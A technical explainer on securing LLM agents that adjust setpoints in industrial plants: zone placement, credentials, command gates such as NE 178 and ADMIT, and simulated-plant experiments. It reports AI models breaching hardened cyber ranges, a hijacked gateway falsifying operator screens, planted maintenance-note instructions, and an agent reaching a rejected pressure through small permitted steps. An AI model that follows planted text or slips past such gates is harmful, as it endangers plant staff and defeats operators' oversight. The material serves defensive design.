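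Remote users should enter through a jump host, a hardened computer in the buffer network that serves as the only way in. It can require a second proof of identity, record the session and close it after a set time. An AI agent outside the plant could connect in a similar way, although its second proof would have to be something like a key stored in separate hardware or an operator's approval.

Old equipment limits how far a plant can take this. Most OT networks have no authentication or encryption, so many controllers cannot verify who sent a command. The plant then has to check commands before they reach the controller, which executes whatever gets past the check. Strict access rules could also lock out an operator during an emergency, so CISA and its co-authors call for emergency accounts that are short-lived and closely audited. Only people should be able to use these accounts, because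 an agent with access to one could bypass every other restriction.

A recent test supports the assumption that intruders will get through the office network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of a hardened, simulated office network in every run they completed, while an older model failed every time. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Even specialists can leave such a gap, since the institute had built the network with a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the architecture. The test included no industrial equipment.

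### Cloud, edge or control zone

An owner also has to decide whether to run the agent in a supplier's cloud, on a server at the plant's edge (on site, but outside the control zone), or inside the control zone next to the supervisory software.

| | Cloud | Plant edge | Control zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Internet travel time plus the model's computing time | Short network delay, but local hardware may run the model more slowly | Shortest network delay, with the same hardware limits |
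| Exposure | Data leaves the site, and any return path crosses the internet | Data can stay on site, and commands cross an internal border | No zone border separates the agent from the controllers |
| Loss of connection | An internet outage stops the agent | The agent survives an internet outage, but not a break in the link to the control zone | The agent keeps running even if the zone is cut off |
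| Who must be trusted | The cloud and AI suppliers, and the staff who manage the border | The plant's administrators and whoever supplies the model and its updates | The same people, with no border to contain their mistakes |

Avoiding delay is a fairly weak reason to put the agent in the control zone. The simulated reactor responds so slowly that a second of internet delay makes no practical difference, and the fastest control loops are too fast for an LLM in any of the three places.

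An owner who uses a cloud service also has to consider what happens to the data. Network diagrams and control logic remain useful to an attacker for years, and CISA warns that measurements used to train a model may persist in it. Foreign suppliers may have to follow their own governments' orders. A plant that runs its own model avoids much of this risk, but it can only use models that its hardware can run and whose developers allow self-hosting.

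A plant can also put a cloud agent in its control zone by accident, because some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agent program then runs inside the zone while the model that makes its decisions runs elsewhere, which exposes the plant to the risks of both arrangements. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product works without a continuous connection and to make sure they can turn off its AI features.

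The plant's edge looks like the best place for an agent that adjusts setpoints on a slow process. The main advantage of placing the agent in the control zone is that it keeps running when the zone loses contact with everything else. That should matter little, because the basic control system has to be able to run the plant without the agent.

### What a permitted connection can carry

Suppose the owner places the agent at the edge and opens one conduit to the supervisory software. If the agent requests 3.3 bar on a day when the vent is sticking, the firewall would let the request through because the sender, destination and protocol are all approved. The interface check would let it through too. Some industrial firewalls can also distinguish read commands from write commands, but that wouldn't block this request because the agent has permission to write.

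The supervisory software connects to many controllers so that it can collect their data and send them setpoints. A controller typically records only that a command came from the supervisory server, not who asked the server to send it. Anyone who can instruct the server can therefore command those controllers. Similarly, an agent with no passwords of its own can command every device that its connector, the program linking it to plant systems, can command. If planted text misleads the agent, the connector also becomes a confused deputy, using its authority on behalf of whoever planted the text.

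In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published a laboratory test that shows how much authority one server can hold. The company had AI models attack an isolated copy of a factory network, with real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, divided into zones as in a working plant. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the models achieved all eight of the company's objectives. In one run, a model went from the outer border to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

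The models found one gateway in the supervisory system that held live, authenticated sessions to fourteen devices, including every PLC they had identified. Control of that gateway gave access to all fourteen and offered a way to send commands to controllers while falsifying operators' screens. That would undermine human approval, because an operator who checks the agent's proposal against those screens would be using false information.

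InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report on the study, says that firewalls, network separation and protective software on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller initially refused a stop command, and a setting for local control prevented a remote motor start in one run. The local setting did not depend on the network, since it blocked remote starts whoever sent them. In other cases, the models tried a different method or route.

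Booz Allen sells security services and describes the findings as preliminary. The models had to stop for human approval before exploiting a weakness or causing a physical effect, so the test did not measure fully unattended attacks. The effect on a real plant would depend on its layout and mechanical safeguards. The models were instructed to attack, unlike an agent that a plant installs to run its reactor. But an attacker who takes over a plant's own agent starts with whatever access the owner gave it, which could include a connection to such a gateway.

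InfoCom reports that Booz Allen recommends separating networks more strictly, reducing remote access, eliminating default and reused passwords, and strengthening security for supervisory applications. Booz Allen also recommends monitoring changes to controllers, because the models were harder to detect when they used normal industrial commands over connections the plant already trusted.

### Giving the agent credentials of its own

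An agent should have its own identity in the plant's systems. Operators in some control rooms share one account, and if the agent used it too, nobody could tell from the log whether a person or the agent had raised the pressure. CISA advises owners to log the AI's identity separately from those of people and ordinary machines. A separate identity also lets staff withdraw the agent's access during an incident without locking out the operators.

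Least privilege means giving each user only the rights its task requires. Suppose each of the fourteen devices behind a gateway like Booz Allen's accepts changes to 50 values. An agent that shares the gateway's sessions can change all 700 values, even if its job requires changing only the setpoints of eight control loops. If it could write only to those eight setpoints, it could still set a bad pressure, but it could not switch off a pump or change an alarm limit.

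Many agent systems give the model separate tools for reading and writing, but this protects the plant only if the tools also use different credentials. If both use the gateway's login, a fault in the reading tool can still lead to a write. A safer reading tool would query the historian's copy in the buffer network with a read-only login. The writing tool would have its own login, valid only for a short list of setpoints, and would run as a separate program so that the agent never handles the password. Control-system gateways at some scientific facilities already separate reading from writing.

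The plant could also enable the login with write access only when needed. CISA's April 2026 guide calls this just-in-time access, which operators often use to restrict suppliers' remote connections to maintenance windows. A plant could enable the login for half an hour while the agent tunes the reactor, then disable it automatically. This suits planned work better than an upset, when a busy operator might enable the login without much thought and the agent could use it for anything its permissions cover.

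Rights become more complicated when an agent works for several people. A maintenance planner who may not change the pressure should not be able to do so by asking the agent. The usual remedy is to give each request only the rights that the agent and the requester have in common:

R = A ∩ P

Here A is the set of actions open to the agent, P is the set open to the person, and R, the set the agent may take for that person, contains only the actions in both. If the agent may change eight setpoints and the planner may change none, R is empty and the planner's request to change a setpoint fails. The rule does not stop prompt injection in every case. An operator with full rights might ask the agent to summarise the maintenance notes when one note contains a planted instruction to raise the pressure. Because the plant calculates R from the operator's rights, it would allow the change. Giving the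 agent only its reading tool for a summary would prevent this.

### Are existing zone rules enough?

Some engineers would treat an agent as one more piece of software and apply their existing rules to it. ISA/IEC 62443 includes requirements for identifying both software and people and for restricting what each may do. *Zero Trust in OT*, a blog post by the OT security vendor Nozomi Networks, reports that the International Society of Automation, which develops the standards, published a paper in 2024 on how the standards can achieve the aims of zero trust. The December 2025 guidance partly supports this view. It tells owners to integrate AI systems like any other new OT system, with safety tests and connections through the existing buffer network or jump hosts. A separate set of rules for AI would cost money and could distract plants that have yet to apply the old ones.

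Others think plants need more. Capra, Forbes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*, a Booz Allen article, that owners must go beyond compliance because threats may already be inside their OT systems. The US National Security Agency warned in 2026 that adding AI to OT creates new risks and openings for attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The December 2025 guidance also supports this view because it lists prompt injection as a risk specific to AI and notes that current AI standards mostly address office systems.

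The disagreement depends largely on how much protection an identity check provides. When a conventional program logs in with the right key, the plant can usually predict what it will do, because its behaviour changes only when someone changes the program or its settings. An agent can log in with the same valid key every day and behave differently after reading one misleading note. Human operators can also be misled, and plants have never relied on logins alone to guard against their mistakes; they also limit the values operators can enter and use interlocks to catch dangerous conditions. The additional controls for an agent may therefore be mostly familiar ones, applied more strictly because an agent can make many more requests in an hour.

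If an agent only reads a copy of the data and no other program acts on its output, existing zone rules are probably enough to keep its mistakes away from the equipment. They are not enough for an agent that writes setpoints, because they don't check whether a setpoint is safe under current conditions. ISA/IEC 62443 can restrict the agent to a reactor's pressure loop, but a program designed with knowledge of the reactor has to check whether a setpoint of 3.3 bar is acceptable while the vent is sticking.

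## What should a gate check before a command reaches the controller?

A gate between the agent and the controller should check who sent each command, whether the sender may give it in the plant's current condition, and what it would probably do to the process. Checks on identity and permission can be exact, although they are only as good as the rules engineers write. Predicting the effect is less certain, but it may be the only way to catch a command that is within its permitted range but still wrong for the plant.

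### The checks in order

Published designs differ in detail, but a full gate would handle a command roughly as follows:

1. Accept only typed commands. The agent fills in a fixed form, such as "set setpoint, pressure loop, 3.3 bar". The gate rejects free text, unknown commands and missing values.
2. Authenticate the sender. The gate verifies a key or certificate, which stops another program from posing as the agent.
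3. Check authority and operating mode. The sender needs the right to give this command in the plant's current mode. Vyas and Mercangöz use three modes: normal, upset (monitoring has confirmed a fault, or an interlock has latched) and emergency (the plant has tripped). Their rule-based gate allows no setpoint changes in an emergency.
4. Check range and rate of change. The value has to lie within its limits, and the step has to be small enough for the process to follow.
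5. Check evidence and procedure. The measurements that the agent cites must appear in the plant's own records, and any preparatory steps must be complete.
6. Predict the consequences. A simulation that starts from the plant's current state compares what happens with the command and without it.
7. Admit or reject. One failed check is enough for a rejection. If the gate changes a command, for example by reducing a large step, it checks the new version from the beginning.
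8. Apply the fallback. After a rejection, the plant follows a response that engineers chose in advance.
9. Log the request, the data behind the decision, the result of each check and the outcome.

This order puts the quick checks first, so the gate doesn't simulate a command that the agent isn't authorized to send. The simulation may take long enough for the process to change, so the gate should read the plant's state again just before it passes the command on.

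### Two requests at the gate

A request for 3.3 bar ordinarily passes these checks. It has the right form, the agent may change the pressure setpoint, the plant is in normal mode, and the value lies between 2.5 and 3.4 bar. For the evidence check, the gate confirms that the pressure loop is in automatic operation and that its measurement is verified.

The prediction is less favourable. Vyas and Mercangöz measure how close a variable is to its upper limit with a margin:

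m = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

Here s is the current value, s₀ the normal value and L the limit, so the margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The normal pressure is 3.0 bar. With the first pressure interlock at 4.00 bar as the limit, the margin at 3.3 bar is (4.00 − 3.3) / (4.00 − 3.0) = 0.7. Their gate simulates the next 30 minutes and rejects a command if any variable would cross a protective limit, or if the lowest margin would be more than 0.2 below what it would be without the command. A command for 3.3 bar would probably take the pressure past 3.2 bar within that time and break the second rule, so the gate would reject it even with a sound vent. An owner who considers 3.3 bar harmless would have to allow a larger loss of margin.

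When the vent is sticking, the simulation gives a realistic answer only if it includes that fault. The researchers' simulation does, because it starts from an exact copy of the simulated plant. At a real plant, someone would first have to notice the fault and enter it into the model. It could help to have the gate reject any increase in the pressure setpoint while the vent is open much further than usual. This rule needs no simulation, but an engineer has to think of it beforehand.

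In the simulated plant, an agent also sent a command that was in range but wrong. Liquid from the top of the distillation column collects in a vessel called the reflux drum. In one scenario the drum leaked, and the agent, which had no gate beyond the basic interface check, lowered the drum's level setpoint. The level controller then drew off more liquid, adding to the loss from the leak. The low-level interlock stopped the plant about 23 minutes into the run, compared with about 46 minutes when no agent intervened.

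Any level setpoint from 16 to 40 kmol would have passed the range check. The agent had the authority to change the setpoint and could have cited a real measurement of the falling level. A procedure that forbids lowering the setpoint during a leak would have caught the mistake, but only if someone had recognised the leak. A 30-minute simulation that included the leak would also have caught it, since the trip came only 13 minutes after the leak began.

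### NAMUR's Verification of Request

The process industry was working on such gates before LLM agents arrived. NAMUR's recommendation NE 178, "Verification of Request", covers software that monitors or optimises a plant from outside core process control, which consists of the existing controllers and the systems directly above them. According to Valve World Expo, NE 178 describes how this software can return recommendations to core process control without endangering the plant or being given details of how its automation works internally.

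*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) sets out the steps, based on an account of the draft. A verification server deals with the outside application, and a second server deals with the controllers and never communicates with the application directly.

The application first proves its identity (authentication), and the verification server checks its rights again with every request (authorisation). In the verification step, the server tests the request against true-or-false conditions that the plant's owner has written. Mapping then turns a general request, such as "stop the water supply to the tank", into a change to a particular valve. At the acceptance step, the system checks whether the plant is in a fit state for the change and whether any required staff are present. Finally, mapping verification checks whether the change is still needed and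 whether every part of it is possible. If any part is impossible, the system rejects the whole request.

Pakala and Diedrich demonstrated the sequence on a simple water tank. When an application requests that the inlet valve be closed, the system closes it only if the water level is above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. A range check alone could not accept this request at one water level and reject it at another.

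Mapping keeps the agent from addressing equipment directly, but it makes the mapping table a trusted component. A wrong entry could cause the wrong valve to close even if the command passes every other check. NE 178 also leaves the conditions to the owner, so the protection depends on how well the owner writes them.

*Verification of Request*, a blog post by the automation supplier Yokogawa, describes three cautious early demonstrations from 2017 and 2018, in which outside software analysed a valve, a flow meter and a pH sensor. The guard admitted only registered applications and values within a set range, and the results appeared as guidance on the operator's station. Yokogawa knew of no complete commercial installation when it published the post.

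### The ADMIT checks

With ADMIT, the agent has to justify each command in a structured record. The record lists the evidence it relies on, the checks it has made, the hazard it is addressing and its reasons. Misra and colleagues designed ADMITBench to evaluate recommendations offline, and Vyas and Mercangöz built its checks into a working gate for their simulated plant. The checks run from T0 to T4:

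| Check | What it examines | A command it can stop | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, record integrity | Whether the record is complete and its references exist | One that refers to equipment the plant doesn't have | A complete record for a harmful command |
| T1, evidence | Whether the cited evidence is in a trusted log and meets the command's requirements | Opening the blowdown valve without evidence about the pressure | Genuine readings that the agent has misunderstood |
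| T2, hazard | Whether the record identifies the relevant hazard | A pressure change whose record ignores overpressure | The right hazard with the wrong remedy |
| T3, admissibility | Authority, operating mode, procedure, confidence and reversibility | A setpoint change after the plant has tripped | An authorised command with a harmful effect |
| T4, consequences | A simulation of the next 30 minutes | Lowering the level setpoint of a leaking drum | Harm that comes later or that the simulation doesn't reproduce |

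A command that fails any one of these checks is ineligible. The agent may also propose verifying a reading, holding or escalating, which ADMIT treats as proper actions when the evidence is poor or the agent lacks authority.

The agent's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. Even if the agent writes "the vent is healthy", T1 requires suitable readings from the plant's log. Each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so later tampering is detectable. The same caution should apply to procedures, so if the record states that the agent has checked a sensor, the gate should look for an independent trace of that check.

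T0 to T3 check whether a command is properly justified and permitted. They don't predict what it will do, so they need no model of the process and are practical for plants that have none. Their answers are consistent because they apply fixed rules, but Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or incorrect limits can make those answers misleading. In the simulated plant, the checks helped some language models far more than others.

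### What the command-gate theorem guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state a theorem about gates of this kind. The LLM proposes an action from a finite set A. A separate program then evaluates an authorisation function:

σ(a, p, c) = allow or deny

Here a is the action, p its parameters and c the context, such as the sender's identity. If the function returns "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real command. The theorem assumes that the gate always gives the same answer to the same inputs, that it contains no LLM, and that every route to execution passes through it. Under these assumptions, no sequence of LLM outputs can cause the system to execute an action outside A or one that σ denies.

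The gate's guarantee follows almost directly from its assumptions, so a plant's engineers should spend their effort on making those assumptions true. Complete mediation, which means that every command passes through the gate, fails if the agent has a second login on an engineering workstation. A second LLM that reviews the agent's commands does not qualify as the gate, because persuasive text might sway it too. The programs that read the proposal and apply the rules must also work correctly. So must the adapter, which could send a pressure that the gate never approved if it confuses two units.

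The theorem guarantees that the system does not execute denied actions, but not that allowed actions are safe. If σ checks only the range, it will still allow 3.3 bar when the vent is sticking. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge this limit and that designing good rules is hard. The guarantee is still useful because it holds even if an attacker controls everything the LLM writes. It doesn't protect the context, though, so if c contains a false pressure reading, the gate will reliably reach the wrong answer.

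Bhattarai and Vu also propose labels that record where information came from, which could help guard against planted instructions. In one of their sample rules, an agent that has just read untrusted material cannot open confidential files until the user confirms. Under a similar rule for setpoints, if the agent requested a pressure change after reading the maintenance notes, the gate would hold the change until the operator confirmed it.

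### Limits that depend on the surroundings

A command's risk can change while the command itself stays the same. Ranathunga, Fernando and Rea (2026), in *When Agents Control Robots*, studied Cobot-Claw, a system in which four AI agents operate an industrial robot arm through plain-language instructions. They propose to sort each command into one of five physical impact tiers:

| Tier | Possible consequence | Response |
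|---|---|---|
| 0 | No physical effect | Permit and log |
| 1 | Fully reversible effect | Permit and log |
| 2 | Reversible with effort, minor risk | Permit if the trust score is high enough, otherwise ask a person |
| 3 | Equipment damage or minor harm | Ask a person, and deny if nobody answers in time |
| 4 | Serious injury or damage to infrastructure | Deny unless two people have authorised it in advance |

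The gate works out the tier just before the action:

tier = max(tool, parameters, context)

Each tool has a base tier, which unusual parameters or the state of the workspace can raise but never lower. Moving the arm might be tier 1 in an empty workspace and tier 3 when a person is nearby. On a reactor, a sticking vent could raise the tier of every request to increase pressure.

The tiers are part of a larger policy model with 25 types of rule, which cover the agents' identities, the information they receive, the tools they may use, the trust they pass to each other and their behaviour over time. Trust between agents matters because an agent that cannot move the arm may still instruct one that can. The potential harm from a planted instruction therefore depends on the most powerful agent it can reach.

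Ranathunga and colleagues tested whether the models would adjust to risk by themselves. They asked for the same sweeping robot movement in three situations: an empty workspace, a fragile glass object below the arm's path, and a person half a metre from the base. The instruction never mentioned speed. They ran each situation ten times with each of two models, for a total of 60 execution traces.

Gemma 4, running locally, moved the arm at about 0.50 radians per second (roughly 29 degrees per second) in all three situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.42 in the empty workspace, 0.17 above the glass and 0.21 near the person. With the person present, its speed ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 across identical requests.

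Ranathunga and colleagues point out that Claude moved faster near a person than near glass, the opposite of what the risks call for. The gap between the two averages is slightly smaller than the standard deviation of the runs with a person present, so the difference may not mean much. The twofold range in speed is more concerning, because a plant can't rely on a speed that changes from run to run. The study covered one task and two models, too few to show how agents behave in general, and it did not establish that any of these speeds was dangerous. But it does support setting the speed limit outside the model. A cap of 0.25, for instance, would have slowed Gemma in every run with a person present and Claude in at least one. The researchers have yet to build the enforcement software, so the traces show why a gate might be needed but can't show how well theirs would work.

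### Who may change the rules

Under NE 178, the plant's owner writes the conditions. The agent should have no way to edit them, because an agent that can widen its own pressure range can get the gate to accept commands outside the owner's limits. Misra and colleagues recommend that engineers treat the rules as a controlled document, with version numbers, human review and a traceable reason for each entry.

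A plant with many agents also has to keep their rules consistent. *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* (van Schalkwyk and Whiteley) recommends changing a rule once and distributing it to every agent automatically. Otherwise, someone has to update each agent by hand and may miss one. But central updates also send a mistaken limit to every gate at once, so it is safer to try each change on one unit first. Operators may need permission to relax a limit during an upset, and that permission should expire automatically.

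### What happens after a rejection or a timeout

The simplest fallback is to hold the last value. This is often reasonable for a setpoint, because the controller keeps working towards the old target. It is riskier for a valve position, because a valve held in place no longer responds to the process. For example, if an agent opens the blowdown valve to relieve pressure and then fails, the valve stays open and the reactor keeps losing hydrogen. Temporary commands should therefore include an end time and a value to return to.

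Doing nothing after the gate rejects a command can also be the wrong response. When the drum leaked, a lower feed rate and a higher temperature setpoint at the top of the column kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended. Depending on the process, a fallback could also restore engineer-approved settings, hand the problem to an operator or begin a controlled shutdown.

Vyas and Mercangöz compare their ADMIT gate with one based only on simulation. If ADMIT rejects every proposal, it sends no new command. The simulation-only gate can choose the best of the imperfect proposals if that proposal is better than doing nothing, and it schedules another decision ten minutes later. The difference matters when a trip is likely either way, because T4 rejects any command whose simulation crosses a protective limit, even one that would delay the trip and give an operator more time.

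Denying a legitimate but slightly wrong command can itself cause unsafe behaviour. Designers of control-system gates faced this problem before LLM agents existed. McLaughlin's *Stateful Policy Enforcement for Control System Device Usage* describes C2, a gate designed to avoid it. In tests on six representative control systems, C2 added less than 3.5% overhead and introduced no new unsafe behaviour.

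The safe response to a timeout depends on the equipment. Denying a command when nobody answers suits a robot arm that can safely stand still, but may not suit a reactor, where the reaction continues. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley warn that stopping an agent abruptly can leave equipment in an unsafe state, and recommend a gradual return to simpler control. If a simulation finishes late, the gate should discard the result and start again from current measurements. If the agent stops responding, the basic control system should carry on with settings that are safe without the agent.

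The gate also has to tell the agent something about a rejection. In the simulated plant, the agent receives the reasons and may make up to four proposals per decision, which helps it correct mistakes. The same feedback could help a manipulated agent adjust its command until it passes. Under NE 178, the response gives only the status of a request and reveals nothing about the plant's internal systems. If operators want to give the agent more detail, limiting the number of attempts is a reasonable compromise.

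### When permitted commands add up to harm

A gate that judges each command separately can miss the effect of several together. Under the margin rule, the gate rejects a single request for 3.3 bar because it would lower the margin from 1.0 to 0.7. But the gate accepts a request for 3.15 bar, which would lower the margin only to 0.85. Once the pressure has settled there, the gate also accepts a request for 3.3 bar, because going from 0.85 to 0.7 is a loss of only 0.15. The agent has reached the rejected pressure in two permitted steps because the gate compared each request with the current state instead of the original one.

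A limit on total change would close this gap:

|s_new − s_ref| ≤ D

The gate compares each requested setpoint with s_ref, the last setpoint a person approved, and rejects it if the difference is more than D. If s_ref is 3.0 bar and D is 0.2 bar, the gate accepts 3.15 bar but rejects 3.3 bar, even if the agent tries to reach it in several smaller steps.

This works for one variable, but changes to several variables can cause harm in combination. When the simulated reactor's vent degraded, an agent without a gate repeatedly reduced the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. Each change was permitted, but together they upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The reflux drum ran low and the plant stopped after about four hours, by which time the vent fault had ended. The same happened when a second LLM reviewed the commands. Similarly, several valid robot movements can combine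 to cause a collision.

A gate can simulate a whole plan instead of its separate commands, or require a person's approval after a certain number of changes. Neither method catches everything. For example, a 30-minute simulation may end before a slow problem appears. The gate should therefore check what each command actually did before it admits the next. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) makes this point about engineering design software, where a program can report that it has saved a file even though the dimension the agent meant to change is still the same. In the reactor, the controller might accept a setpoint of 2.8 bar while the pressure stays at 3.0 bar. This difference is a sign of the sticking vent, and a gate that detects it can reject requests for higher pressure until someone has inspected the vent.

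## How have such gates performed in experiments?

In experiments, gates have helped most when the agent was weak or could intervene repeatedly. They often made little difference with more capable models, and some blocked commands that were harmless or useful. Most of the evidence comes from simulated plants, although one team has let agents change setpoints on real equipment.

### Twenty faults in a simulated chemical plant

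Vyas and Mercangöz compared five arrangements on their simulated reactor and distillation column. In all five, a command first had to pass the basic interface check.

- No validation: every command that passes the interface check goes to the plant.
- LLM judge: a second call to the same model reviews each proposal and accepts or rejects it.
- Digital twin: a simulation that starts from the plant's current state predicts the next 30 minutes with and without the proposal.
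- Fixed checks: ADMIT's checks T0 to T3, which predict nothing.
- Fixed checks with prediction: the same checks plus T4, ADMIT's 30-minute simulation.

The agents faced 20 scenarios. Ten had a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that read 1.2 bar too low, and ten combined two or three faults. The researchers first ran each scenario without an agent to see when the plant would stop. They then made the faults last at least ten minutes beyond that point, so an agent had to keep the plant running past it. With no agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

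A plant stop usually means that an interlock worked as intended. The results therefore show how well each arrangement kept the plant producing, but provide much less information about how often someone might have been hurt.

All four language models were small. GPT-5 nano ran on two schedules. With repeated decisions, it could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. With event-driven decisions, which the other models also used, it acted once when a fault appeared and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, with the average time per decision in brackets.

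| Model and schedule | No validation | LLM judge | Digital twin | Fixed checks | Fixed checks with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
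| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

On the event-driven schedule, the three stronger models cut the stops from 18 to seven without validation, and validation added little. With fixed checks, GPT-5 nano dropped to five stops, but Qwen3 rose to eight, and Mistral had seven in every arrangement. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be due to chance.

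Validation helped GPT-5 nano more when the model could act every five minutes. On that schedule, there were nine stops without validation and five with either the digital twin or the fixed checks. An agent that acts more often has more chances to do harm. For example, repeated changes to the feed and pressure emptied the reflux drum. The two schedules also differed in how the system diagnosed faults and explained rejections, so frequency may not fully explain the difference.

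The number seven probably recurs in the table because most arrangements failed in the same seven scenarios. Four involved a loss of condenser cooling and three involved a leaking reflux drum. If a model already handled the other 13 scenarios, a gate could help only by preventing a failure in one of these seven.

Giving the agent more information didn't reliably help either. The researchers reran six scenarios that had ended in failure, this time giving the agent an operating manual and descriptions of the control loops and process dynamics. In several trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still proposed sending more liquid from the reflux drum back to the column while the drum was running dry.

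### Why the smallest model gained most

Llama 3.2 3B had 13 stops without validation and seven with fixed checks. Under the benchmark's assumed prices, its savings compared with having no agent rose from $109,000 to $235,000. Most of that money comes from a charge of $20,000 per stop, so the savings largely reflect the number of stops.

Blocking bad commands doesn't fully explain why Llama did better with the checks. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama without validation sent no command, even though a standby pump was available. With the fixed checks, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that ADMIT's structured record and the feedback on rejected proposals may have guided the model towards a usable command. Their experiment can't separate this effect from the benefit of blocking bad commands.

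If the form accounted for most of the improvement, a plant owner could get much of the same benefit by asking the agent better questions. But a form would not stop a manipulated agent.

In a separate, direct test of blocking, the researchers wrote a bad proposal for each of the 20 scenarios, and the fixed checks blocked 12 of them. The blocked proposals were four attempts to bypass a protective function, six requests for blowdown or emergency cooling without the required evidence, and two that skipped steps in a procedure. Vyas and Mercangöz present this as an illustration of how the checks work, not an estimate of how often they would succeed. Misra and colleagues likewise warn that passing ADMIT's checks is not a safety certification.

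### An LLM as the judge

Using a second LLM as the gate gave mixed results. Stops rose from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions and from 13 to 15 for Llama. They fell from 7 to 6 for GPT-5 nano on the event-driven schedule and stayed at 7 for the other two models.

The judge received the proposal, the plant's readings, the suspected fault and the command limits. It had instructions to check whether the command addressed the fault, moved the process in the right direction, stayed away from protective limits and was proportionate. It accepted some proposals that preceded a plant stop and rejected others that could have helped. Because the judge was the same model as the agent, it may have shared the agent's misunderstandings.

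*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents in general, recommends that a fixed rule's rejection should always override an LLM's approval. The judge in the simulated plant already worked this way, because it received only commands that had passed the interface check. This limits the damage from a judge that approves too much, but not from one that refuses a useful command while a tank is filling up.

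The evidence for LLM judges is better outside industrial plants. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports a test on 630 actions by software agents, in which fixed rules alone missed 6.1% of the unsafe actions. Adding an LLM judge that intervened only when confident cut this to 0.9%, while false alarms stayed at 2.1%. At worst, the judge issued a warning about a harmless action; it never blocked one. An LLM judge in a plant might likewise be more useful for warning the operator about commands that pass the fixed checks than for deciding alone whether to block them.

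### Four faults beyond any single command

The condenser cools vapour from the top of the distillation column into liquid, which fills the reflux drum. In four scenarios, the condenser's cooling effectiveness falls to 0.2, either alone or with other faults. Less vapour condenses, so the pressure in the column rises and the drum receives less liquid. When this was the only fault and no agent intervened, the drum's low-level interlock stopped the plant about 13 minutes later.

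The pressure controller responds by opening the cooling-water valve further, but the valve is already about 60% open in normal operation. At a given temperature difference, the available cooling is proportional to

u × η

where u is the valve opening and η the effectiveness. If η is normally 1, the product is normally 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. With the fault and a fully open valve, it is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, or a third of the usual cooling. No pressure setpoint can restore the rest.

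Vyas and Mercangöz used a search program to look for a remedy when the monitoring system confirmed each fault. The program tried the available commands one at a time, including standby pumps, feed changes, blowdown, emergency cooling and new column temperatures. In the four condenser scenarios, no command kept the plant within its limits for the simulated 30 minutes, so the program escalated the problem. A combination of commands or extra equipment might still work.

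In such a case, the best an agent can do may be to recognise the problem early and request a controlled shutdown. The gate would be correct to reject all the agent's other proposals, even though the run still counts as a plant stop.

### Refusals and delays

Rejection counts are a poor measure of a gate's performance. With repeated decisions, the digital twin accepted GPT-5 nano's first proposal in only 3% of cases because it initially required a full return to normal operation. Yet this arrangement tied for the fewest stops, probably because it could fall back on the best partial remedy. A gate with the same standard but no fallback would have left the plant without a remedy much more often.

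ADMIT's rejections were more often due to faulty records, such as missing procedure steps or references to evidence that wasn't in the log. Some of the rejected commands may have been useful. The study did not measure how many were, but Qwen3's extra stop with the fixed checks is consistent with useful commands being rejected.

Adding a prediction to the fixed checks did not generally help. Stops rose from five to six and from five to seven in the two GPT-5 nano tests, and from seven to nine for Llama. They fell from eight to seven for Qwen3. One possible reason is that T4 also rejects commands that would only have postponed a stop.

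Validation also takes time and computing power. On the event-driven schedule, GPT-5 nano used about 0.9 million tokens (the units of text for which AI suppliers charge) over 20 scenarios without validation, 4.8 million with fixed checks and 8.0 million when the checks included a prediction. Model charges for all 100 of these runs came to only $1.58, so the added time is the more serious drawback. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a simulation can catch problems that rules miss, such as a temperature target that the cooling system can't reach, but that even a short simulation takes up most of the time per attempt. With GPT-5 nano and the digital twin, simulation took 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions.

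This delay did not affect the simulated plant, because Vyas and Mercangöz paused its clock during each decision. In the fastest single-fault scenario, the plant stops 6.9 minutes (about 414 seconds) after the reflux pump fails. Mistral with the digital twin took an average of 405 seconds per decision. With the clock running, an average decision would have left about nine seconds to notice the failure and start the standby pump. GPT-5 nano with fixed checks, at 28 seconds, would have had plenty of time. Faster hardware would help the local models, but the stop counts in the table make the slowest arrangements look better than they would with the clock running.

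### An agent on a distillation column

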